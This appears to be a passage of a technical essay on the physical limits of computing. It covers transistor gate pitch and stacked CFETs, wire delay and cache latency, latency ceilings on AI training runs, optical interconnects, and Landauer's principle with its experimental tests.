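Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, after a length, but the name no longer corresponds to any dimension of the chip. IBM (2026) announced a "0.7 nm" technology in June and took the name literally on its research blog, describing the transistors as 0.7 nanometres wide. That is about the width of three silicon atoms. In the roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre that develops future processes with the major chipmakers, neighbouring gates at the 0.7 nm node are 42 nm apart.

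Gate length and gate pitch describe a transistor's size better. Gate length is roughly the distance electrons travel under the gate, and corresponds to the width of the barrier in Zhirnov's model. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, so it also includes the metal contacts and insulation between the gates. It largely determines how many transistors fit in a row.

Gate length has stopped shrinking well above the model's 1.5 nm. Zhirnov and colleagues cite a 2001 industry roadmap that projected 9 nm by 2016. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems* (IRDS) later succeeded that roadmap. According to *Negative Capacitance Enables FinFET Scaling Beyond 3nm Node* (2020), the 2018 edition of the IRDS listed gate lengths of 18, 16, 14 and 12 nm for nodes named "5", "3", "2.1" and "1.5", and treated 12 nm as the limit.

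Transistors start to leak before tunnelling through the barrier becomes severe. When the source and drain are close together, the drain voltage lowers the barrier that the gate is supposed to control. Engineers can restore the gate's control by making the channel thinner and wrapping the gate around it, as in the newest transistors. Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, estimate that gates much shorter than 10 nm need silicon channels less than 3 nm thick. Electrons move less easily through such thin silicon, partly because they scatter off its surfaces. But the trade journalist Dave Lammers reports that Intel made laboratory transistors with 6 nm gates and channels 3 nm thick, without any loss of electron mobility.

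Materials only one molecular layer thick would allow shorter gates. In simulations by Xi and colleagues at imec, a single layer of molybdenum disulphide, 0.7 nm thick, delivered the required current with a gate about 4 nm long, while a silicon sheet 4.5 nm thick needed a gate of about 12 nm. But the new material didn't reduce the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, because the contacts need about as much space with either material. In their design for imec's A2 node, which lies beyond the end of its published roadmap, the gate takes up 10 nm of a 36 nm pitch, and contacts and insulation take up the other 26 nm.

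Forecasters have repeatedly expected gate pitch to shrink further than it did. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the engineers behind the IRDS expected conventional shrinking to end around 2024, with gate pitch at 24 nm. The pitch is still about twice that. In 2022 the IRDS expected it to fall only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. imec has also become more cautious. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* (Samavedam), an earlier presentation, gave 36 to 40 nm for the A7 node and beyond, whereas its 2026 roadmap gives 42 nm at A7.

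### Stacking transistors

In the 2026 roadmap, density more than triples by 2038, even though gate pitch falls by less than a fifth. Most of the gain comes from reducing the height of standard cells, the ready-made blocks of a few transistors from which designers assemble a chip. This height is measured across the surface of the chip. Engineers use the area given by gate pitch times cell height as a rough guide to density. The table uses dimensions from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last two columns follow from them.

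| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

The number after the A is a nominal length in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 is a "1.4 nm" node. The roadmap is a research centre's projection, and manufacturers' dimensions differ from it. Tom's Hardware lists a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of at least 160 nm for Intel's 18A, a 2 nm-class process. It also lists a gate pitch of 45 nm for TSMC's older N3. TSMC plans to start high-volume production of its own A14 in late 2028, so large quantities would arrive in 2029.

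If the roadmap holds, density will double about every seven years, compared with every two years in Moore's 1975 forecast. The smaller pitch contributes a factor of 1.2, and the lower cells contribute 2.6.

Engineers plan to make cells that much shorter by stacking transistors. CMOS circuits need two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which respond in opposite ways to the gate voltage. Today they sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, one lies on top of the other, which can double the density without shrinking any horizontal dimension. According to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, the design will enter production most likely from A7 onwards.

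Manufacturers can make both layers of the stack in a single sequence of steps, which means etching and filling very deep, narrow structures. Or they can make the layers separately, which simplifies each step but requires flipping the wafer and aligning the two sides precisely. imec thinks the first method will probably reach production sooner.

Several companies have made working examples. Lammers reports that TSMC built a stacked inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at a gate pitch of 48 nm, and TrendForce, a market research firm, mentions a TSMC test circuit with around 1,000 transistors. Samsung has presented stacked transistors with a 42 nm pitch, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026). IBM's 0.7 nm technology, which also relies on stacking, puts nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, almost twice the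 density of the 2 nm chip that IBM unveiled in 2021.

Mass production is much harder than a demonstration. When imec improved its method of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer, the share of them that survived rose from 45 to 85 per cent. A commercial processor contains billions of transistors and can tolerate very few failures. Stacking also puts more heat sources under each square millimetre.

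The area figures also give an estimate of how far density is from the limit in Zhirnov's model. Each unit of area in the table holds roughly one n-type and one p-type transistor, so a transistor now takes up about 3,200 nm². The model's smallest switch takes up 2.1 nm², so density could rise about 1,500-fold, or ten to eleven doublings, before reaching the limit. The roadmap projects fewer than two of those doublings by 2038. Density growth has therefore slowed far below the limit, mainly because of contacts, leakage and the difficulty of manufacture.

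The ceiling on how many switches fit applies to a single layer, not to the whole chip. A second layer doubles the number, and further layers would raise it again. Stacking does much less for speed, because each transistor still takes about as long to switch.

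## Distance, wires and the speed of light

A switch can't respond until a signal reaches it, so a computer's speed depends on the distances between its switches as well as on the switches themselves. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Signals inside a chip travel much more slowly because wires have resistance.

### Crossing a chip

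In one cycle of a clock with frequency f, light travels a distance of c/f, where c is the speed of light, 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. At 1.83 gigahertz, about the clock rate of an Nvidia H100, this is

3 × 10⁸ ÷ (1.83 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 metres

or 16 cm. A circuit that has to send a request and receive the reply within one cycle can reach only half as far, 8 cm. The largest chips are about 3 cm across, so light could cross an H100 in about a fifth of a cycle.

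An electrical signal takes several cycles to make the same journey. The voltage at the far end of a wire changes only after charge has flowed along the wire, and resistance slows the flow. Suppose each unit of length has resistance R₁ and capacitance C₁. The charge for a short piece dx at distance x has to pass through a resistance of R₁x, which delays it by about R₁x × C₁dx. Adding up the pieces along a wire of length L gives

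delay ≈ ½R₁C₁L²

A wire's delay grows with the square of its length because doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the capacitance to charge.

A copper wire 100 nm wide and 250 nm tall has a resistance of roughly 1 ohm per micrometre and a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre. These values give a signal delay of 1 picosecond over 0.1 mm, 100 picoseconds over 1 mm, and 10 nanoseconds over 1 cm. Light covers a centimetre 300 times faster.

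Engineers avoid the square by dividing long wires into segments and placing a repeater, a small amplifier that restores the signal, at the end of each. If every segment has length s and every repeater adds a delay t, then

delay ≈ (L/s) × (½R₁C₁s² + t)

For a fixed segment length s, the delay is proportional to the wire length L. The best segment length is √(2t/R₁C₁), at which the wire and the repeaters each cause half the delay. If each repeater takes 10 picoseconds, the copper wire above needs one about every 0.3 mm, and a signal crosses a centimetre in 0.63 nanoseconds instead of 10. The signal still travels at only about 5 per cent of the speed of light. It takes 1.9 nanoseconds to cross a 3 cm chip, which is between three and four cycles of an H100.

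Repeaters use energy because each one has its own capacitance to charge. Markov's *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014) reported that repeaters made up 50 to 80 per cent of the logic gates in high-performance chips, and that wires and repeaters together used 30 to 60 per cent of the energy.

Smaller transistors make the problem worse. Shrinking a wire's width and height by 30 per cent roughly doubles its resistance per unit of length and leaves its capacitance per unit of length about the same. A wire between neighbouring switches also gets 30 per cent shorter, so its delay hardly changes (2 × 0.7² ≈ 1). But a wire that crosses the chip stays the same length, and without repeaters its delay doubles. With repeaters that have become 30 per cent faster, the delay still rises by about 20 per cent. In the thinnest wires, electrons also scatter off the rough edges, which adds resistance.

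According to Markov, switches caused most of the delay in circuits until about 2000, and wires have caused most of it since. Chipmakers responded by adding layers of thick wires above the thin ones. Thick wires are faster, but fewer of them fit. A typical chip went from four layers of equally spaced wires in 2000 to as many as 16 layers, with some wires 32 times thicker than others.

### Why larger memories are slower

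Distance also makes large memories slower than small ones. If each bit takes up a fixed area on a flat chip, a memory of N bits has a width proportional to √N, and the average distance to a bit grows at the same rate. In a solid block, the distance grows as the cube root of N. Signals travel at a limited speed, so for large memories the access time must grow at least as fast as

N^(1/2) on a flat chip, or N^(1/3) in a solid block

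Making a memory a thousand times larger therefore multiplies the travel time by about 32 if the memory is flat and by 10 if it is a block.

Processors work around this with caches, small memories that hold copies of the most frequently used data. In AMD's Zen 4 processors, the first-level cache (L1) holds 32 kilobytes and takes about 4 clock cycles to read. L2 holds 1 megabyte and takes 14 cycles, and L3 holds 32 megabytes and takes about 50. From L1 to L3, capacity rises about a thousandfold and access time about 12-fold. The square-root rule would give a 32-fold increase in access time, but it covers only travel time, and reading even the smallest cache includes some fixed work, such as finding the right row of cells.

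Outside the chip, distance accounts for much less of the delay. Main memory is often about 10 cm from the processor, and light could make the round trip in under a nanosecond. Reading from memory takes closer to 100 nanoseconds, mostly because its densely packed cells are slow to read and each request passes through several controllers.

### Does data movement grow with the square of distance?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, because movement "scales quadratically with distance". He points to caches as the clearest example, since L1, L2 and L3 use the same technology but the larger ones are slower because they are further away.

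The claim is true of some quantities and false of others:

| Quantity | Growth with distance L |
|---|---|
| Delay of a plain wire | L² |
| Delay of a wire with repeaters | L |
| Delay of an optical fibre | L |
| Energy to send one bit along a wire | L |
| Memory within reach on a flat chip | L² |
| Memory within reach in a solid block | L³ |

Delay grows with the square of length only in wires without repeaters, and engineers add repeaters to long wires, where quadratic growth would add the most delay. The cache example is evidence against quadratic delay. The capacity of a flat cache grows with the square of its width, so if delay did too, a cache with a thousand times the capacity would be about a thousand times slower. Zen 4's L3 has about a thousand times the capacity of its L1 but is only about 12 times slower.

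Dettmers is right that wires have improved less than switches, but a better argument for a quadratic mismatch concerns how much data a chip can exchange with the outside. Markov points out that when the connections run along a chip's edge, their number grows with the perimeter, while the number of circuits grows with the area. A chip twice as long and twice as wide has four times as many circuits to supply with data but only twice as many connections. Spreading the connections over the chip's surface removes the mismatch for a flat chip, but the mismatch returns when designers stack circuits in many layers.

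### One chain of steps or many

The speed of light, c, sets a minimum latency. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, and that result has to travel a distance D, the calculation can't run faster than c/D steps per second, however much hardware it uses. This limit is 10 billion steps per second across a 3 cm chip and 3 million across a 100-metre hall.

Throughput has no such limit, because a second machine can run a second chain of steps at the same time. A long link can also carry many signals at once. A 100-metre optical fibre carrying 100 billion bits per second has about 50,000 bits in transit at any moment. The fibre's length delays the first bit by half a microsecond but doesn't lower the rate at which bits arrive.

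Many problems fall in between, because processors can share the work but have to combine their results into one answer. Markov describes a limit that Fisher derived for such problems in 1988. Suppose processors fill a plane and a signal moves from one to the next in each step. After t steps, a processor can have received signals from about t² others, each of which has carried out at most t operations. At most about t³ operations can therefore have affected its answer, so a calculation with T operations needs at least about T^(1/3) steps. In three dimensions, the minimum is about T^(1/4). A calculation with a trillion operations would need at least 10,000 steps on a flat machine and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one, though the number of layers in the three-dimensional machine must grow with the problem.

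This limit is far too loose to constrain AI training. For a training run of 10²⁸ operations, it allows a flat machine to finish in about two billion steps, or about two seconds at one step per nanosecond. Real training runs take months partly because developers can afford only so many chips. But the usual training method also involves a long chain of dependent steps, which leads to a much tighter limit.

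### Latency limits on training

A language model consists of layers, each of which multiplies numbers representing the text by large matrices of adjustable weights. During training, the model processes a batch of text one layer at a time. The calculation then runs backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, and the next batch starts with the new weights. Each layer has to wait for the previous layer, and each batch for the previous batch.

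Within these constraints, developers can divide the work among chips in four ways. Chips can take different parts of the batch, different parts of a matrix, or different layers, with several portions of the batch moving through the layers at once. In sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), chips can also hold different groups of weights. Each method requires chips to exchange data, and the amount each chip exchanges grows as developers spread the work over more chips.

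Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how far this can go. For a training run of a given size, their simulation estimates the model's shape, tries every way of dividing the work, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. It assumes that chips never fail and that work divides evenly between the groups of weights, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

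Efficiency falls when chips spend too long waiting for data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, so it stays fully busy only on matrices with at least about 900 rows and columns. Spreading a training run over more chips leaves each chip with smaller pieces of the matrices. For ordinary (non-sparse) models on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. For the older A100, this threshold is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100's is lower because a server of H100s does arithmetic about three times as fast as a server of A100s but has only twice the network bandwidth (data carried per second). Making chips faster without improving their connections therefore lowers the threshold.

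Latency eventually makes larger runs impossible, however many chips a developer buys. The calculation is short. Each layer in the simplified model needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 in a row for every batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow at least 9 microseconds for each, based on a measured minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a small multiplication on an A100 and a similar delay in the network. From this,

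time per batch ≥ 400 × 9 µs = 3.6 milliseconds

batches in three months ≤ 2.2 billion

At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for using computation efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, which implies a model with 430 trillion weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Lower latency would raise this limit quadratically, because more batches would fit in the same time, allowing both more text and a larger model.

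Latency is harder to overcome than limited bandwidth, because adding chips does not speed up a cluster limited by latency. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips makes each one less efficient but still speeds up the cluster as a whole. With work divided in four ways, for example, a thousand times as many chips might run at 18 per cent of the original utilisation and still do almost 180 times as much work.

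Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. The table gives the size of run at which efficiency starts to fall for non-sparse models.

| Hardware | Training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All chips joined by links as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, latency ten times lower | 9 × 10³¹ |

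Neither improvement achieves much alone, but together they raise the threshold by just over three orders of magnitude. However, the gain mentioned in the paper's conclusion is at most two orders of magnitude.

The speed of light contributes little to the present limit. Light travels 2.7 km in 9 microseconds, much further than the length of most data centres, so nearly all of the delay comes from chips, switches and software. Distance would matter more if the delay fell tenfold, to 0.9 microseconds. Light travels only about 180 metres through glass fibre in that time, and a cluster large enough for such a run could easily be longer than that.

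The limit also depends on how large a batch can usefully be. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, so training needs fewer updates. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra text is mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their main simulations that this size grows as the sixth root of training computation. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root. On that assumption, the point at which efficiency falls moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and the latency limit could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, a run that would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Still, the choice between these two growth rates shifts the point at which efficiency falls by five orders of magnitude, far more than any plausible improvement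 in wiring would.

Training a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule recommends could bring the limit closer. Developers often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For the same total computation, it requires more batches and therefore a longer chain.

The largest training runs of 2026 are well below all these thresholds. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's database, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 1/21 of the compute at which efficiency starts to fall on H100s. About half of the models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, but some leading models used much less compute than Astra. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP.

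Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest runs keep growing at that rate, they will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2028 and the latency limit in 2033. Epoch AI puts growth for leading language models at about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach the latency limit in late 2032.

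Cost will probably limit training runs before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. A three-month run at the latency limit would need about 1.4 billion H100s working at their full 8-bit rate, roughly 90 times the world's stock of AI computing power in January 2026.

Their model covers only training on existing text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the successful ones. It normally writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. With 100 layers, two successive multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, so an answer of 100,000 tokens written this way takes at least three minutes. Developers can shorten this by guessing several tokens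 ahead and checking them together, but extra chips mostly let them generate more answers at once.

### Optical links

Chipmakers are starting to replace some electrical connections between chips with optical ones. At high data rates, a signal in a copper cable becomes too weak to use after a metre or two, which restricts the fastest copper connections to chips in the same rack. Data centres already use optical fibre over longer distances, usually with a plug-in module that converts electrical signals into light at the edge of a box. Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels a few millimetres or centimetres instead of crossing a circuit board, so it needs less power.

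Nvidia plans to introduce the technology in its Ethernet switches, which connect separate systems, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). NVLink, Nvidia's faster network for chips that work together as one system, will follow in 2028. Copper versions will remain available. NVLink connects 72 processor packages in a rack of the Blackwell generation and will connect 144 in 2027. With optics, Nvidia expects to connect 576 or 1,152.

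For large training runs, this is a step towards the third row of the table above, in which every chip has a fast connection to every other. It does little for the second row, because optical signals take about as long to arrive as electrical ones. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and signals in a good copper cable are at least as fast. Converting between electricity and light adds a little more delay at each end. Hollow fibres, in which light travels through air or a vacuum, could bring the signal close to the speed of light in a vacuum.

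Optics could reduce latency more within a chip, where the alternative is a wire with repeaters. Light in a silicon channel moves at roughly a quarter of its speed in a vacuum, about five times as fast as a signal in the copper wire calculated above. It could cross a 3 cm chip in 0.4 nanoseconds instead of 1.9, although converting between electrical and optical signals at each end would offset some of the time saved. Markov notes that optical links are still limited by the speed of electromagnetic waves.

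Separately, Nvidia is using chips designed by Groq to generate text with less delay. Tom's Hardware lists a new version for each year from 2026 to 2028, and the 2028 version will connect directly to NVLink. Faster electronics can remove much of the present delay, but once most of what remains is signal travel time, engineers can reduce the delay further only by placing chips closer together, which makes them harder to cool.

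## The least energy an operation can use

The heat from closely packed chips depends on how much energy each operation uses. Thermodynamics sets a minimum, the Landauer limit, for operations that discard information. Experiments have come very close to this limit, but only by working slowly. An ordinary switch that is fast and reliable needs nearly a hundred times this minimum.

### Landauer's principle

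Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the limit in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). He called an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs give 0. Landauer's principle holds that such an operation releases, on average, at least

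kT ln 2

of heat for every bit of information it loses. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings.

The second law of thermodynamics sets the least heat that resetting a bit can release. A system that could be in any of W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 therefore has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 1 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. The second law says that total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

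Landauer also explained the result mechanically. Suppose a particle sits in one of two wells, as in Zhirnov and colleagues' switch. Someone who knows the particle is on the left can push it over the barrier and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side. A computer's reset has to work without that knowledge, so it must apply the same force wherever the particle starts. Without friction, no such force can bring the particle to the same end state from both wells. Frictionless motion can run backwards, and the reversed motion would have to take a single starting point to two different ends, which deterministic mechanics forbids. The reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

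The minimum depends on how much information is lost. An AND gate with random inputs takes in 2 bits and outputs only 0.81 bits of information, because its output is usually 0. If the machine then discards the inputs, it loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT. (Landauer's paper gives 1.18 kT for an equivalent example, apparently because he left out the factor ln 2.) Resetting a row of bits that are all known to be 0 requires no minimum energy, if the procedure uses that knowledge.

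Computing itself has no minimum energy. A NOT gate loses no information, since its output determines its input, and reversible logic can carry out whole calculations without losing any. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which charge moved across a resistor without erasing known information, and the heat released was far below kT ln 2, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

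### Experiments with single particles

The heat involved is so small that nobody tested the limit directly for fifty years. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, created Landauer's two wells with a laser beam that switched 10,000 times a second between two points in water. A glass bead 2 micrometres across could rest at either point. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to 2.2 kT, moved the water to push the bead into the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

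Slower erasures released less heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) fitted the average heat with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the time spent pushing the bead, in *Information and thermodynamics*, a longer account of the experiment. The constant was 0.72 kT, close to the predicted limit of 0.69 kT. At ten seconds, the fit gives about twice the limit. Some individual runs released less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead the right way. The principle allows this because it applies only to averages.

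In this first test, the bead sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising, so it reached the correct well in at most about 95 per cent of erasures, and the average covered only those runs. The researchers did not measure the heat from raising and lowering the barrier, but estimated from simulations that it was about a tenth of the limit.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided both problems by creating the wells in software. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located a particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied the electric force that a real pair of wells would have exerted on it. A barrier of 13 kT made accidental escapes very rare. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, the researchers lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the wells, so the particle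 could end up in either one. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The difference is strong evidence that erasure takes work because it reduces two possible states to one, not because the barrier moves.

Both experiments counted only the energy exchanged between the particle and the water. The lasers, cameras and computers used vastly more.

### Norton's objections

The philosopher of science John Norton has argued for two decades that the standard derivations of Landauer's principle are unsound. In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), he objected to treating random data as if it were thermal disorder. A memory holding random data is still in one definite state, so our ignorance of which state it is in does not obviously give it extra thermodynamic entropy. Physicists also often use the principle to defend the second law against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and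 so seems to create a temperature difference without doing work. They argue that the demon must eventually erase its memory, and that erasure produces enough entropy to save the law. Norton found this defense circular because the proof of the principle already assumes the second law.

Landauer had anticipated the point about definite states. He argued that a circuit resetting a long random series of 0s and 1s must dissipate the same average energy as one resetting thermally scrambled bits, because the same procedure has to work for both values. The experiments support this. Bérut and colleagues knew where the bead was at the start of each run, but their procedure didn't use this knowledge, and the average energy dissipated was still close to kT ln 2. The charge of circularity matters much less to an engineer, who can assume the second law holds, than to someone defending the law.

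The experiments show that particular procedures can approach the limit, but the claim that no procedure can beat it rests on theory, because no experiment could test every procedure. The philosophers Short, Ladyman and colleagues offered a proof meant to avoid the assumptions that Norton rejects, and he replied in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) that the processes allowed in such proofs could be combined to break the second law. He thinks the theory leaves out thermal fluctuations, which would disrupt the near-perfect molecular machines it relies on. If he is right about the fluctuations, real machines need more energy than Landauer's limit suggests, so his criticism gives little reason to expect computing to use less energy.

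### The cost of reliability

Zhirnov and colleagues' formula for thermal errors shows how much energy a reliable switch needs, and it follows from the definition of entropy. Suppose that one state of a bit has an energy E above the other. To reach the higher state, the bit must take E from its surroundings, whose entropy falls by E/T. Since entropy is k ln W, the number of arrangements available to the surroundings shrinks by a factor of e^(E/kT). All arrangements are equally likely, so the bit is in the wrong state with a probability of about

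ε = e^(−E/kT), which gives E = kT ln(1/ε)

A chip with 10¹¹ transistors that each switch 10⁹ times a second has 10²⁰ chances for error per second. Limiting it to about one error a day requires an ε of 10⁻²⁵, and so an E of about 58 kT. Limiting it to one error a year would take only 6 kT more, because the energy grows with the logarithm of the reliability.

Storing a bit requires a high barrier for the same reason. In Bérut and colleagues' experiment, the bead hopped between wells about every 10 seconds when the barrier was 2.2 kT and about every 3,000 seconds when it was 8 kT. An electron hits the barrier far more often than a bead in water does. If it hits the barrier once every picosecond, a barrier of 47 kT is needed to keep it in place for ten years on average.

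A high barrier doesn't have to produce much heat. Jun and colleagues used a barrier 13 kT high, yet erasure took only 0.71 kT because they changed the wells gradually and the particle stayed close to equilibrium. The energy becomes heat when a switch changes abruptly. In one of Landauer's models, the circuit lowers the energy of the target state by E and lets the particle fall into it, which releases all of E. Conventional logic works similarly. Such a switch must dissipate at least 58 kT per operation, or 84 times the Landauer limit, to achieve an error rate of 10⁻²⁵. Landauer calculated that other errors, which occur when the switch has too little time to settle or stored bits decay, would be more common in this model, so the energy needed would be somewhat higher.

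### A silicon memory cell

In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT found that the type of cell used in a computer's main memory (DRAM) cannot reach the Landauer limit even with unlimited time. The cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor behind a single transistor. Theirs was made of silicon and was small enough for a neighbouring transistor to count individual electrons on the capacitor. They erased a bit 1,998 times near 300 kelvin, letting the charge settle fully at each stage. The heat always exceeded the Landauer limit, and it rose as they made errors rarer.

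This happens because of how the cell holds its data. A bead in a double well can rest in either well, so both values are stable, whereas a capacitor's charge has only one resting level at a given voltage because its energy has only one minimum. A stored 0 or 1 stays away from that level only because the transistor keeps the charge from moving. When the transistor opens at the start of an erasure, the charge falls to its resting level and releases heat, and erasing more slowly cannot prevent this. The researchers expect the same constraint in many other circuits, since most are made of transistors and capacitors.

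A theoretical follow-up, Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, gives a formula for this unavoidable heat when the capacitor holds many electrons:

Q = ½z²kT

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average stored charge and the boundary between 0 and 1. An error rate of 2.6 per cent requires a z of 1.9, and the heat is then 1.9 kT, about three times the Landauer limit for erasure with that error rate. For an error rate of 10⁻²⁵, z is 10.4 and the heat is 54 kT, close to the 58 kT of the abrupt switch.

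Smaller cells could do better. As the capacitor shrinks, each added electron takes more energy. Once that energy is at least about four times kT, the capacitor in effect holds either zero extra electrons or one, and the cell behaves like a double well. At room temperature this requires a capacitance below one attofarad (10⁻¹⁸ farads), about a tenth of that in the NTT device. Shimizu and colleagues say that present single-electron technology can achieve this. But their estimate allows an error rate of 2.6 per cent, which is far too high for a practical memory. The signal for reading the bit also shrinks to about one electron.

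Cooling the NTT device below about 25 kelvin would have a similar effect, but it would not lower the total energy below the room-temperature limit, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat out. For each joule the device released at 25 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator would release 12 joules at 300 kelvin, which exactly cancels the saving.

### The cost of speed

Fast erasure costs more because friction grows with speed. Moving a particle a distance Δx through a fluid in time τ takes a force proportional to Δx/τ, and therefore work proportional to (Δx)²/τ. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least possible total when the experimenter has full control over the shape of the wells. For two narrow wells a distance Δx apart, the work W needed to erase a bit lies between these bounds:

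ln 2 + (Δx)²/(8Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + (Δx)²/(2Dτ)

D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the particle wanders at random. The two extra terms differ by a factor of four because a very fast erasure only has to push the particle just past the midpoint, which is half the distance to the centre of the other well. The particle can settle into that well afterwards.

The earlier experiments were not very efficient by this standard. The extra heat was 5.7 times the theoretical minimum in Bérut and colleagues' experiment and 3.1 times in Jun and colleagues'. The ideal procedure requires sudden jumps in the shape of the wells, which no apparatus can reproduce exactly. *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (2026) finds that under a more limited form of control, the minimum work for very fast erasure still scales as 1/τ.

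The beads needed many seconds because they were large and moved through water. Electrons in silicon diffuse about ten billion times as fast (D is around 36 square centimetres per second) and have only nanometres to travel. For wells 20 nanometres apart and an erasure lasting 10 picoseconds, the upper bound on the added energy is less than a hundredth of kT. This estimate is rough because the formula is for motion dominated by friction, which is only partly true of electrons over such short distances. Still, speed alone would probably add little to the energy an ideal single-electron switch uses.

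Real circuits use much more energy for speed than theory requires because they move many electrons at once and change voltages abruptly. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) also lists precise timing, leakage and moving data among the overheads that keep hardware's energy use many orders of magnitude above the limit.

### From erasures to FLOP per joule

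Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) describes how to calculate a ceiling on energy efficiency by dividing this number by the number of bits erased per FLOP. If each 8-bit operation requires ten erasures, the ceiling is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

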